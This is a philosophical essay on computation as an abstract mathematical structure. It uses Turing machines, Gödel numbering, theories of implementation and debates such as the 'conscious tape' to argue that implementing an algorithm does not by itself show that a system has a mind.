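# Computation as an abstract structure, and why implementing an algorithm does not by itself settle whether a system has a mind

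## What does a formal definition of computation say?

Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols according to fixed rules. People did it by hand for centuries before anyone built a machine for it. In the 1930s, the logicians Alan Turing, Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Emil Post and Stephen Kleene turned this informal idea into a mathematical one. Their work led to a branch of mathematics with theorems about which problems such rules can solve. Like other branches, it can mostly be studied without considering physical objects.

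Since the 1960s, many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held that the mind is a computational system, or that thinking is a kind of computation. These views are called the *computational theory of mind*. Some go further and hold that anything that carries out the right computation thereby has a mind, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or something else. They are using a mathematical notion to settle a question about physical things, and how far it can settle that question depends on what the mathematical definitions contain.

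### Functions, algorithms, programs, runs and processes

The word "computation" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, illustrates the differences.

Rapaport's *What Is Computation?* (2001) describes a *function* as a set of input-output pairs. For example, the greatest-common-divisor function pairs the input (119, 544) with the output 17. The set contains infinitely many other pairs, but it doesn't specify how to find the output for a given input. An *algorithm* is a method for getting from input to output in definite steps. Euclid's algorithm divides the first number by the second. If the remainder is zero, the second number is the answer. Otherwise, the second number replaces the first, the remainder replaces the second, and the process repeats. One function can have many algorithms. For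 example, trying every number from the smaller of the two downwards until one divides both would give the same answers as Euclid's algorithm.

A *program* expresses an algorithm in a computer language, and many different programs can express the same algorithm. A *run* is the sequence of steps produced by following the algorithm from a particular input. In his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth works through the run of Euclid's algorithm for 119 and 544. The pair (119, 544) becomes (544, 119), then (119, 68), (68, 51) and (51, 17). Dividing 51 by 17 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 17.

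The last of the five items is the physical *process*, the only one that has a place, a date and a temperature. A laptop that finds the 17 does so in a particular room, in a tiny fraction of a second, and warms up slightly. A schoolchild with a pencil may need five minutes. The two processes have almost nothing physical in common, but both go through the same run.

### A machine that adds one

Turing introduced his machines in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). A *Turing machine* has a tape divided into cells, each of which holds one symbol or is blank, and a head that scans one cell at a time. It also has a finite list of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head completely determine the machine's behaviour, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls the determinacy condition.

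A full description of the machine at one step has three ingredients: the internal state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Turing called this the "complete configuration", and *configuration* for short will do. The *transition rule* settles which configuration follows each configuration. (Some writers call the whole configuration a "state", which invites confusion, since a machine with only two internal states can have infinitely many configurations.)

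Here is about the simplest machine that does anything useful. It has two internal states, A and H, and its behaviour fits into three lines:

- In state A, over a 1: leave the 1 alone, move one cell to the right, stay in state A.
- In state A, over a blank: write a 1, stay on that cell, change to state H.
- In state H: halt.

Suppose the tape holds 11, with the cells numbered from 0, and the machine starts in state A over cell 0. It then passes through four configurations.

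| Step | Internal state | Tape | Cell under the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 11 | 2 (blank) |
| 3 | H | 111 | 2 |

If the machine starts at the left end of a block of *n* ones, it always finishes with *n* + 1 ones, so it computes the function "add one" for numbers in tally notation. If the tape extends to the left of the block, a different machine could compute the same function by stepping once to the left and writing the extra 1 there. It would go through only two configurations after the starting one, however long the block is.

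The transition rule has a compact mathematical form. Write a configuration as (*q*, *T*, *i*), where *q* is the internal state, *T* the tape and *i* the number of the cell under the head, and write *T*(*i*) for the symbol in that cell. Then the rule is a function *F* on configurations:

- *F*(A, *T*, *i*) = (A, *T*, *i* + 1) if *T*(*i*) is 1;
- *F*(A, *T*, *i*) = (H, *T′*, *i*) if *T*(*i*) is blank, where *T′* is the same as *T* except for a 1 in cell *i*;
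- *F*(H, *T*, *i*) = (H, *T*, *i*), the usual way of expressing that nothing further happens.

A run is a sequence of configurations C₀, C₁, C₂, … in which C₀ is a permitted starting configuration and every Cₖ₊₁ is *F*(Cₖ).

That is the whole definition of *F*. It contains none of the action verbs in the three-line description, where the machine moves, writes, changes and halts. "The machine writes a 1 in cell 2" has become the fact that C₃ has a 1 where C₂ has a blank. The configurations have an order but no durations, so a nanosecond or a century might separate C₁ from C₂. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich gives a definition of a run with the same form in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, and he writes, "We abstract from the physical computation time." He calls the time that remains logical.

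The definition also leaves out causation. C₂ follows C₁ in the sense that *F* pairs them, just as a table of squares pairs 3 with 9 without 3 causing 9. The definition contains an order and a pairing, but no energy or material.

A run shows only part of what the machine does. The run from 11 visits four configurations, while *F* covers every configuration, including those with a tape of 1111 or of 1 followed by a blank and another 1. Something could therefore match the four rows of the table without matching the rest of *F*. Like the table, *F* is a set of pairs, though a larger one.

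### Knuth's definition, and the quarrel about algorithms

Knuth's general definition of computation includes no machine parts like Turing's tape and head. Knuth defines a *computational method* as a quadruple (*Q*, *I*, Ω, *f*). *Q* is a set whose members represent the configurations of the computation, and its subsets *I* and Ω represent the inputs and outputs. The computational rule, *f*, is a function from *Q* to *Q* that maps every member of Ω to itself. Each input *x* yields a sequence with *x*₀ = *x* and *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ). The sequence terminates in *k* steps if *x*ₖ is its first member in Ω. An algorithm is a computational method whose sequences all terminate.

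The adding machine fits the definition. *Q* is the set of its configurations, *I* contains those with state A at the left end of a block of ones, Ω contains those with state H, and *f* is the function *F*. The run from 11 terminates in three steps. Euclid's algorithm also fits, with numbers in place of tapes. Knuth's *Q* for it consists of single numbers, pairs of numbers and quadruples of numbers, and the last entry in each quadruple marks a step of the method.

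Before giving this definition, Knuth lists five features of algorithms informally, and one of them does refer to the world. An algorithm should be *effective*, meaning that someone with pencil and paper could in principle carry out its operations exactly and in a finite length of time. Knuth points out that his quadruple leaves this out, so *f* might involve operations that no person could perform. He repairs the omission by restricting *Q* to strings of letters with a step number attached and *f* to simple replacements of one string by another. This replaces a condition about what people can do in a finite time with a further condition on sets and functions, as normally happens when an informal idea about computing is made precise.

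Turing and Knuth may have picked the wrong definitions. Computer scientists do not agree about what an algorithm is, and a better definition might include what theirs leave out.

Gurevich complains that Church and Turing defined the computable functions but not algorithms. On his account, a sequential algorithm has a set of states (his word for configurations), a set of initial states and a one-step transformation. He also postulates that each state is a structure in the logician's sense, a set of elements with named functions and relations on it, and that each step examines only a bounded part of the state. Another postulate makes the nature of the elements irrelevant, since it requires that any structure with the same pattern as a state of the algorithm also be one of its states.

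Moschovakis (1998) argues in *On founding the theory of algorithms* that definitions like Knuth's describe implementations and miss the algorithm. His example is mergesort, which sorts a list by sorting each half and merging the results. Translating mergesort into machine steps from Pascal, C and Lisp produces three different step-by-step procedures with an equal claim to be mergesort. He argues that they share something more abstract, which he calls a recursor and derives from the equations that define the sorting method. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, instead defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it, much as Gottlob Frege took the number 42 to be the class of all sets with 42 members. He concedes that whether two programs express the same algorithm is "really a subjective decision".

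*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise relation captures what it is for two algorithms to be the same. The modern version of Euclid's algorithm uses division, while a version closer to Euclid's own text uses repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a Turing machine that works in tally notation, the question does not arise, because the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, which makes the two versions the same.

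None of these proposals brings time, cause or material back into the definition. Gurevich defines an algorithm using structures and a function on them, Moschovakis uses solutions to equations, and Yanofsky uses classes of programs, which are more abstract than the programs themselves. They disagree about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same algorithm. This matters to anyone who believes that a mind depends on *which* algorithm a brain carries out, but it doesn't affect whether algorithms are abstract.

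*The Church-Turing Thesis*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that most computer scientists regard algorithms as abstract entities but disagree about whether an algorithm must be physically implementable. The computer scientist David Harel, for example, considers algorithms that someone could program to run on some computer, even one that nobody has built yet. This seems to be an exception because it mentions physical machines, but it assumes that we already know what it is for a physical machine to run a program, which the mathematics does not define.

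### From abstract to concrete

Philosophers call this gap the *problem of computational implementation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which the mathematical theory studies, from concrete computation, which happens in physical systems such as laptops and perhaps brains. *Implementation* is the relation that holds between the two when a physical system carries out an abstract computation. An account of implementation should explain why a laptop counts as a computer and a rock does not. It should also distinguish systems that compute from systems that can only be modelled on a computer. A program can simulate a river, but it does not follow that the river computes anything.

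Computer scientists already have a precise notion of implementation, but it relates abstract structures to each other and does not cover physical systems. In an exercise, Knuth asks readers to define what it means for one computational method to simulate another, and so to make "Program X is an implementation of Algorithm Y" rigorous. The program is represented by all possible configurations of a machine's memory and registers, together with a function for single machine actions, which makes it another quadruple. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, suggests there may be a chain in which algorithms implement functions, programs implement algorithms and processes implement programs, and he notes that both ends of an implementation can be abstract. Something physical enters this chain only at the last link, from program to process.

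The oldest account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s and is now called the *simple mapping account*. A *mapping* assigns abstract computational states to physical states. On this account, a system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's successive states match the computation's steps. For example, if the computation goes from C₁ to C₂, a system in a physical state that maps to C₁ must next enter one that maps to C₂. Any mapping is allowed. Later accounts add restrictions, such as requiring that the physical states cause one another, and philosophers still disagree about which restrictions to adopt.

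We can now use the notion of implementation to state the two claims about minds from the beginning more exactly. One is about explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the computational theory of cognition as the view that the computations a cognitive system performs causally explain its behaviour. A psychologist might explain in this way why people recognise faces as quickly as they do. The psychologist starts with creatures that plainly have minds and asks how they do what they do.

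*Computational sufficiency* is the stronger claim that there is a computation C such that every physical system that implements C has a mind. It applies even to systems about which we have no prior opinion, and if it is true, nothing besides the computation needs checking. It does not follow from the claim about explanation. The geometry of a bridge may explain why the bridge stands, but a drawing with exactly that geometry cannot carry traffic. Similarly, someone could accept every computational explanation in psychology and still think that minds also require a living body, a certain kind of causal organisation, or something nobody has identified yet.

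The strength of computational sufficiency also depends on what "implements" means. A looser definition lets more systems implement C, so the claim implies that more systems have minds.

### The argument

Everything is now in place for the argument against resting a mind on the definition alone.

1. A precise definition of a computation specifies relations among the parts of a mathematical structure, and nothing more.
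2. Whatever has parts that stand in those relations under some mapping satisfies the definition.
3. For any computation, including whichever one is supposed to suffice for a mind, there are static and ordinary objects with such parts.
4. We do not believe that all these objects have minds.
5. So satisfying the definition is not enough for having a mind.

Step 3 sounds the least likely, but small cases make it easier to accept. The table of the adding machine's run is a static object whose rows are in order, and each row is related to the next exactly as *F* requires. A four-storey house also works if we map the ground floor to C₀, the floor above it to C₁ and so on, and treat "directly above" as "follows". The house is a weaker case because the table has columns for the tape and the head, while nothing in the house's floors corresponds to either, so the mapping has to supply all of that detail.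 A table for a computation the size of a mind would be absurdly long, but length is no objection in principle. A single large number can encode the same information, and Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary physical systems go through states that match any computation from a very broad class.

The conclusion contradicts computational sufficiency only if implementing a computation means no more than satisfying its definition under some mapping. It does not imply that computers lack minds or that computation has nothing to do with thinking. Cognitive scientists who make only the claim about explanation can accept all five steps, but they still need some account of implementation for "the brain computes" to be informative about brains.

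Some philosophers reject step 1 of the argument because they think that computation involves meaning. They hold a *semantic account*, on which to compute is to process representations. As Jerry Fodor put it, there is "no computation without representation". On this view, a definition that mentions only relations leaves out something essential. Fodor also discussed two computers that go through identical internal steps, although one simulates the Six Day War and the other a game of chess. If they perform different computations, the difference must come from what their symbols are about, because the relations among their configurations are the same. A defender of this view then has to explain how symbols can be about anything without a mind to interpret them.

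Most philosophers who have worked on implementation reject step 2, in particular the words "under some mapping". They accept that the mathematics is purely relational, but deny that a physical thing carries out a computation merely because somebody can pair its parts with the right configurations. Perhaps the states must cause one another, or the system must be one that *would* have made the right transitions from other starting points, which is the *counterfactual condition*. This is a strong reply, but it makes the sufficient condition for a mind the computation plus a physical requirement that is not in the definition of the computation. Someone then has to explain why that requirement should make the difference between a mind and no mind.

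Someone who accepts loose mappings could still dispute step 3, arguing that a mind needs the whole transition rule and a printed run contains only a few of its pairs. But a book could contain the whole rule for a finite machine. With a tape limited to ten cells, the adding machine has 2 × 1,024 × 10 = 20,480 configurations (two internal states, 1,024 possible tapes, ten positions for the head). A book could list each one next to its successor, given some convention for what happens at the end of the tape. Real computers also have finite memory, so limiting the tape is fair. If the book still fails to compute, that must be because nothing in it would ever go from one configuration to another, which is an objection to step 2.

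The remaining step, step 4, states a belief and proves nothing about stones or books. A defender of computational sufficiency can consistently reject that belief and conclude that minds are far more common than most people think. But the mappings are as easy to find for a patient under anaesthetic as for the same patient awake, so a theory that accepts all of them cannot use the computation to distinguish the two states.

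## How can a single number encode a whole computation?

In 1931, Gödel assigned whole numbers to the formulas and proofs of a mathematical theory, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. This technique, called *Gödel numbering*, also works for computations. The machine that adds one is small enough for us to encode a whole run as a number.

### The adding machine in numbers

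Each configuration has an internal state, a head position and a tape, so we first need to pack three numbers into one. Let *s* be 1 for state A and 2 for state H, and let *h* be the number of the cell under the head. For the tape, count a 1 in cell *i* as 2 to the power *i*, count blanks as nothing, and call the total *t*. The tape 11 gives *t* = 1 + 2 = 3, and the tape 111 gives *t* = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The code of the configuration is

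2ˢ × 3ʰ × 5ᵗ.

No two configurations share a code, because a whole number splits into prime factors in only one way. For example, 750 equals 2¹ × 3¹ × 5³, so it decodes to state A, head over cell 1, and tape 11.

| Step | State | Cell under the head | Tape | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 11 | 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5³ = 250 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 11 | 2¹ × 3¹ × 5³ = 750 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 11 | 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250 |
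| 3 | H | 2 | 111 | 2² × 3² × 5⁷ = 2,812,500 |

The same trick then packs the four codes into one number, as powers of the first four primes:

2²⁵⁰ × 3⁷⁵⁰ × 5²²⁵⁰ × 7²⁸¹²⁵⁰⁰.

This number, *N*, has about 2.4 million digits, though it encodes a run of only four short rows. At 3,000 digits a page, it would fill about 800 pages.

The machine's steps have turned into arithmetic as well. When the head moves right, *h* goes up by one, which multiplies the code by 3. This takes us from 250 to 750 and then to 2,250. Writing a 1 in cell 2 adds 4 to *t* and so multiplies the code by 5⁴, or 625. The change from A to H multiplies it by 2, and 2,250 × 625 × 2 is 2,812,500. In general, the code that follows *c* is:

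- 3*c*, if *s* is 1 and cell *h* holds a 1;
- 2 × 5ᵐ × *c*, where *m* = 2ʰ, if *s* is 1 and cell *h* is blank;
- *c* itself, if *s* is 2.

We can even use arithmetic to check whether cell *h* holds a 1. It does if dividing *t* by 2ʰ and dropping the remainder gives an odd number.

### Kleene's T predicate

We can check without a machine whether *N* encodes a halting run from the tape 11. We factor *N* into primes and look at the exponents. The first should be 250, each later one should follow from the one before by the three rules, and the last should have exactly two factors of 2, which means state H. *N* meets all three conditions.

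Kleene made this kind of check general. His predicate *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*) is true exactly when *y* encodes a halting run of program *e* on input *x*. The program is also encoded as a number. *Normal Form Theorem for recursive functions* (Mayr, 2023) codes a Turing machine line by line. The adding machine's first line (in state A, over a 1, leave the 1, move right, stay in A) becomes 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11² = 25,410. The exponents of the primes give, in order, the old state, the symbol under the head, the new state, the symbol to write and the direction of the move.

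Kleene's *normal form theorem* then states that for every computable function *g* there is a number *e* such that, for every input *x*,

*g*(*x*) ≃ *U*(μ*y* *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*)).

The expression μ*y* means "the least *y* such that", and *U* extracts the output from the last configuration of the run. Because some programs never halt on some inputs, the sign ≃ means that both sides have the same value or neither has one. For the adding machine and the input 2, we apply the formula by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes. The first to pass is *N*, and the last configuration it encodes has three ones on the tape, so the output is 3.

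This is an impractical way to add one to two, but the formula interests logicians because it needs only one open-ended search, the one for *y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that *T* and *U* are primitive recursive, which means roughly that calculating them never requires a search without a limit fixed in advance. The theorem does not depend on Turing's machines. Davis (2016) recalls in *Kleene's T predicate* that Kleene's first version, in 1936, coded derivations from systems of equations. He also recalls later applying the method to Turing machines himself, where it went more smoothly.

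### Facts about runs that nobody carries out

"Program *e* halts on input *x*" now means that there is a number *y* for which *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*) is true. This is a statement about whole numbers, like "there is a prime between 90 and 100." If it is true, it would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer.

Some of these runs are far too long to carry out. Mathematicians have looked for the two-symbol, six-state Turing machine that, started on a blank tape, takes the most steps before halting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, reports a proof that this maximum number of steps exceeds a tower of ten million 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The number that encodes such a run is even larger, but it exists in the same sense as *N* does.

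We may not even be able to find out whether a run exists. Kleene used *T* to show this in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers*. Suppose some program *p* halted on input *a* exactly when program *a* never halts on input *a*. Given its own number as input, *p* would halt exactly when it never halts, so there is no such program. No algorithm can tell us, for every program, whether it halts on its own number, because we could easily turn such an algorithm into *p*. A version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows too. No formal system can prove all the true statements of the form "program *a* never halts on input *a*" and no false ones, because a program that searched its proofs for the statement about its input, and halted only if it found one, would be *p*.

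Gödel's theorem is also used in an argument about the mind that is easy to confuse with the one about implementation. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that human insight exceeds that of any machine. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, we can construct a sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the sentence is true. The usual reply is that we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent, and we may have no way of knowing that about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Their argument is about what computation can achieve. Even if a machine matched people at every task, we could still ask whether carrying out its computation is enough for a mind.

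### Other codings

The number *N* encodes the adding machine's run only under the coding we chose. Mayr uses another, which puts the tape in the power of 3 and the head position in the power of 5, and which represents the tape itself as a product of primes. On his coding, the machine's starting configuration is 1,458 instead of 250, and moving right multiplies the number by 5. The number 750 stands for the tape 11 with the head over cell 1 on our coding and for a blank tape with the head over cell 3 on Mayr's, and nothing about the number itself makes either reading the right one.

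We could also keep our coding but swap *N* and 17, so that 17 encodes the run. That seems like cheating, because 17 has no structure that resembles four configurations.

Logicians require a coding to let us recover an expression's structure from its number, and to make elementary steps on expressions correspond to simple calculations. Kleene's claims about *T*, for instance, hold for a "suitably chosen Gödel numbering". Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, shows what can go wrong when a coding doesn't meet these requirements. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Grabmayr takes such a theory and gives its theorems even numbers and all other expressions odd ones. Under this coding, "is a theorem" becomes "is even". The theory can easily prove that the number for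 "0 = 1" is odd, so it appears to prove its own consistency.

No algorithm can produce the even-and-odd coding, because assigning the numbers would require deciding which sentences are theorems. Grabmayr therefore requires an acceptable coding to be computable, and he proves that the second theorem holds for all acceptable codings. The logician Peter Smith instead proposes accepting a coding if algorithms can translate between it and a standard one. Grabmayr objects that this works only if the standard coding is itself computable. If we took the even-and-odd coding as the standard, Smith's test would approve the wrong codings.

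So even in pure mathematics, not every mapping counts. Philosophers have proposed similar restrictions on mappings from physical systems, including limits on their complexity, but the logicians' restriction is too weak for a theory of mind. It allows us to swap *N* with 17, because a computer can follow our old coding with two exceptions. In fact, for any finite run and any number, some computable coding assigns that number to that run. Logicians never have to decide which number *really* encodes a run, because their theorems hold under every acceptable coding. Someone who thinks that a particular number has a mind because of the run it encodes would have to decide this.

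### Could abstract existence be enough?

A run exists regardless of the coding, which only determines which number encodes it. A defender of computational sufficiency could therefore claim that the abstract run, rather than the number, has a mind, whether or not any physical system ever carries it out.

In *The Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2007) argues that the physical world is a mathematical structure. He assumes that a physical reality exists independently of humans, and argues that a complete description of it must make sense to aliens or computers that lack human concepts such as "particle". The description can therefore contain only abstract entities and the relations between them, which is what he means by a mathematical structure. He also holds that two structures with exactly the same pattern of relations are the same structure, and concludes that the world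 is the structure that describes it. To avoid having to explain why only one structure should be physically real, he proposes that all of them are. Some contain "self-aware substructures", observers who find their own world as real as we find ours.

Tegmark argues that an unchanging structure can contain a changing mind, just as unchanging spacetime contains moving objects in Einstein's physics. Seen from outside spacetime, two orbiting particles are like two intertwined strands of spaghetti. An observer is a much more complicated bundle of strands, and experiences its length as the passage of time. A computer simulating a universe would therefore only need to store the universe's history, not calculate it. Tegmark thinks that a complete description of our universe might fit on a memory stick, and that it would be absurd if the stick's existence affected whether that universe was real. He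 notes that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a related view, in which every program that halts corresponds to a physical reality.

This position avoids the problem with 17. Tegmark encodes structures as numbers (the group with two elements becomes 11220000110), but he treats each number as one of many equivalent labels for a structure. On his view, minds belong to the structures, not the labels.

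The argument is weakest where it moves from the description to the world. A complete description of a fire gives off no heat, and most people would say that the fire has something the description lacks. Tegmark rejects the possibility that the universe has properties beyond its structure, because such properties would have no observable effects. That may be a good reason to leave them out of physics, but it is less convincing for consciousness, since each of us seems to know about our own experience without observing it from outside. A defender of computational sufficiency can't assume that experience is only a pattern of relations, because that is the point in dispute.

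Some of Tegmark's critics object that if all structures exist, so does every universe we can imagine, including one with an omnipotent God. He replies that "God created Adam and Eve" does not describe a mathematical structure until we remove the ordinary meanings of its words, which leaves three elements and a relation between one of them and the other two. This removes omnipotence, and doing the same to a description of a brain might also remove experience. Tegmark allows that further entities and relations could encode what the words meant. But he then has to assume that relations can encode awareness, and nobody has shown which ones would. *And the math will set you free* (2015), which is sympathetic to his project, concedes that the idea of a self-aware Turing machine still needs a rigorous definition.

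The theory also has to explain why we shouldn't expect our surroundings to dissolve into noise a moment from now, since if every structure exists, some presumably contain observers to whom this happens. Tegmark doubts that worlds full of miracles would be regular enough for observers to evolve in them, but he admits that physicists do not know how to calculate the probabilities of what observers will see, even for less exotic multiverses. *And the math will set you free* adds a difficulty about counting. If most observers live in structures like our universe, the simplest way for other structures to contain observers may be to simulate structures like ours. Observers would then be infinitely more likely to find themselves in a structure that contains such simulations than in one like ours.

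If the abstract run were enough for a mind to exist, switching on a computer would never create a mind, and destroying the computer would never end one. I suspect that most people who think a computer could be conscious do not believe this.

The problem of codings also arises when we ask what it means for a mathematical structure to "contain" a mind. The whole numbers, with addition and multiplication, are a mathematical structure, and using *T*, we can define every halting run of every program within it. If a structure contains whatever we can define in it under some coding, then ordinary arithmetic already contains every mind that a halting computation could produce, and Tegmark's other universes aren't needed to contain those minds. If containing a mind takes more than that, Tegmark needs a rule for deciding which codings count.

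## Is a computation written out on paper still a computation?

The adding machine's run can be encoded as the number *N*, which has no location or date, or written as four rows on a sheet of paper, which has both. Whether anything is then computing depends on how the rows got onto the paper and what happens to them next. People who argue about "pen and paper" often fail to distinguish four arrangements that match different parts of the formal definition.

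### A calculation, a record, a replay and a table

In a *hand calculation*, someone writes down the row for C₀, finds the instruction that applies to it, writes the row for C₁, and continues until the machine reaches state H. This meets every part of the definition of a run. The three lines of instructions also give the person the whole transition rule, so they could have worked through a tape of 1111 as well. It would be odd to deny that this is computing, since Turing arrived at his machine by analysing what a human clerk does with pencil and paper.

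The *record* is the sheet that remains afterwards. Its rows still form a run, because each row is what *F* gives for the row above, but they are now ordered only in space. The sheet contains only three of the pairs in *F*. It doesn't show that anyone calculated anything, because a photocopier could have produced it. Conversely, someone who works at a blackboard and erases each configuration before writing the next calculates just as much but leaves only the answer.

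In a *replay*, the configurations again appear one after another. If we draw each row on its own page of a flip-book and let the pages fall, we see the head move right twice and the machine write a 1. The pages are ordered in time, and causes are at work, since each page falls after the one before it has gone. But the drawings don't affect which page falls next. C₂ would still follow if somebody pasted a picture of a horse over C₁, so physically the flip-book works as little more than a page counter.

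A *full table* is the book of 20,480 entries that pairs each configuration of the ten-cell adding machine with its successor. It contains all of *F*, but no configuration in it is the current one. The run from 11 is in there, scattered over a few entries, and so is every other run. If we add a bookmark and a reader who keeps moving it to the successor's entry, we have a hand calculation again. (The philosopher Ned Block's well-known lookup table is different, because it pairs inputs directly with outputs and skips the configurations in between.)

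| Arrangement | Configurations | Part of *F* | What brings about the next configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | One run, in turn | All, as instructions | A person applies the rule to the current one |
| Record | One run, all at once | Three pairs | Nothing |
| Replay | One run, in turn | Three pairs | The movement of the pages |
| Full table | All of them, all at once | All, as pairs | Nothing |

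Changing the paper shows the difference between a computation in progress and a finished record. Suppose somebody adds a 1 to the tape in the row for C₀. If the clerk has not yet written the next row, every later row comes out differently, and the final tape is 1111 instead of 111. On the finished sheet, the other rows stay as they were and no longer follow from the first. The same happens in the flip-book. In the full table, changing one entry leaves the other 20,479 unchanged.

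The simple mapping account doesn't capture this difference. Antognini uses a version of it in a blog post against computational theories of consciousness, and he requires the match only while the program runs. He does so because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any machine, so if we demanded a perfect match at all times, nothing would count as a computer. But the flip-book also passes his test, because its pages match the configurations from beginning to end. Antognini warns that a stricter definition has its own problems. If we rule out complicated mappings, for example, we need a way to measure their complexity, and he sees no clear one.

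### The conscious tape

Phil Goetz's *The conscious tape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the record of a computation as a problem for people who, like Goetz, hold a computational theory of consciousness. He had noticed that when he explained consciousness, he switched between saying that a computation produces it and saying that it is the computation itself.

If a computation *produces* consciousness, then only its output matters. An output spread over time carries the same information when we write it down in a static form. So if a Turing machine computes consciousness and summarises the result on its tape, the tape is conscious. We could object that the information stops being conscious when it stops moving, but Goetz doesn't think a computationalist can say this. Computationalists already accept that a mind could move from neurons to Tinkertoys (a wooden construction toy), and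 moving it to a static form doesn't seem to him a bigger change.

If consciousness *is* the computation, the process matters. Goetz finds this more satisfying, but he thinks it abandons computationalism. In a computational analysis, he argues, we examine outputs and internal representations, and never attribute to one method a by-product that another lacks. We could still compare processes by how long they take or how much heat they give off when they erase information, but he doubts that either could make something conscious.

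Goetz is too quick to reject this second claim. Computer scientists distinguish between sorting methods that always give the same output, and a computationalist can likewise say that a mind depends on the algorithm. But this doesn't rule out a conscious tape, because we can write down the intermediate steps as easily as the output. One commenter at first resisted the idea of a conscious tape, then realised he had been picturing one that held only a small final result, such as a chess move. He thought a tape with the machine's entire history seemed rich enough to be conscious.

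Another commenter answered that a log of a program is not the program, but granted that a machine that replays the log would reproduce the original consciousness. This position is hard to defend, because the replaying machine reads line 500 and then line 501 without working out either from the other. If the log is not conscious, it is difficult to see why showing its lines one at a time would produce consciousness. The first commenter made a similar point, replying that tracing a thought in the log requires essentially the same interpretation as tracing it in the working machine.

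Several replies concern time. According to one, the tape already contains time and we are outside it, so the consciousness within the tape can be as lively as ours. This explains how a static object can represent a sequence of events, but a railway timetable does that too, without containing any moving trains. The tape contains an order, and the dispute is about whether an order is enough for anyone to experience time.

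A Turing machine can be represented mathematically without time. The function *F* is such a representation, and in it the head's movement is only a difference between two numbers. A commenter on the opposite side argued that a timeless representation seems impossible in principle, because the machine needs a moving head. That may be true of physical machines, but then the requirement for time comes from physics or from a theory of implementation, not from the mathematics.

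One commenter proposes that consciousness is relative. If we simulate a universe with a mind in it and save the final state on a tape in our universe, the mind is conscious relative to the simulated universe but not relative to ours, unless the two interacted while the simulation ran. That would explain why the tape seems inert. The proposal fits less well with another commenter's example of a sealed computer sent away from Earth at nearly the speed of light and never heard from again. He would still rather it simulated people in a utopia than people in hell. Anyone who agrees thinks that carrying out the calculation matters even if its output never reaches us, and that suffering can matter even if it isn't suffering relative to us.

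Records and tables also differ greatly in size. One commenter estimates that the retina takes in about ten million bits a second. At that rate, a record of one day's visual input would need 864 billion bits, or 108 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A table with a row for every *possible* day of visual input would need 2 to the power of 864 billion rows. It matters which of the two someone is imagining when they feel that such an object would be too vast to dismiss.

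### The dormant machine

A commenter called Nisan asked whether we would be morally obliged to turn on a switched-off Turing machine that has no input devices but would, if it ran, carry out the computation of a person. If we would, there seems to be an easy way to do it. Without inputs, the starting configuration determines everything that follows, so we can encode the configuration at step *n* as the starting configuration together with the number *n*. Writing down the starting configuration and letting a counter run would then be enough. If we don't have to turn the machine on, we might as well destroy it, since the abstract machine will exist anyway.

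The adding machine shows what is wrong with the counter. We can encode its run from 11 as (11, 0), (11, 1), (11, 2), (11, 3), and the code is valid because anyone who knows *F* can recover each configuration from it. But to find out what (11, 3) stands for, we have to apply *F* three times, which means doing the whole computation ourselves. The counter would also go through the same numbers for the tape 1111, where the machine halts after five steps instead of three. Nothing in the counter makes it stop at 3 for 11 and at 5 for 1111.

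Another commenter replied by replacing the machine with a patient in a coma. We could also encode the patient's later states as a starting state and a number, but nobody would start a stopwatch and conclude that the patient was doing well. Nisan answered that a patient who woke up would respond to the world, whereas the machine resembles someone with no senses, whom it may not be kind to wake. That is a fair point about whether to switch the machine on, but the comparison still shows that a number that identifies a state is no substitute for the state, even when nothing from outside interferes. It does not show what the patient has that the stopwatch lacks, though an obvious candidate is that each of the patient's states causes the next, while the stopwatch would keep running in the same way if the patient died.

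### A thousand years of arithmetic

Unlike these puzzles about records and counters, an argument from 2025 is about the hand calculation itself, in which each row depends on the one before. That November, the Co-Sentience Initiative, a project on consciousness research, announced a website called Computational Functionalism Debate, with 42 arguments for and against conscious computers. The site defines *computational functionalism* as the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The claim that it is sufficient is close to computational sufficiency, with "consciousness" in place of "a mind".

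According to the website's pen-and-paper argument, which Vasco reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, if an algorithm makes a computer conscious, then writing out the same algorithm by hand, one multiplication at a time, would have to produce the same experience. This would include the experience you are having this second. The calculation might begin a thousand years from now and take another thousand years, but the experience would still seem to last only a second, and it would belong to some physical structure within the paper calculations. Most people find this hard to believe.

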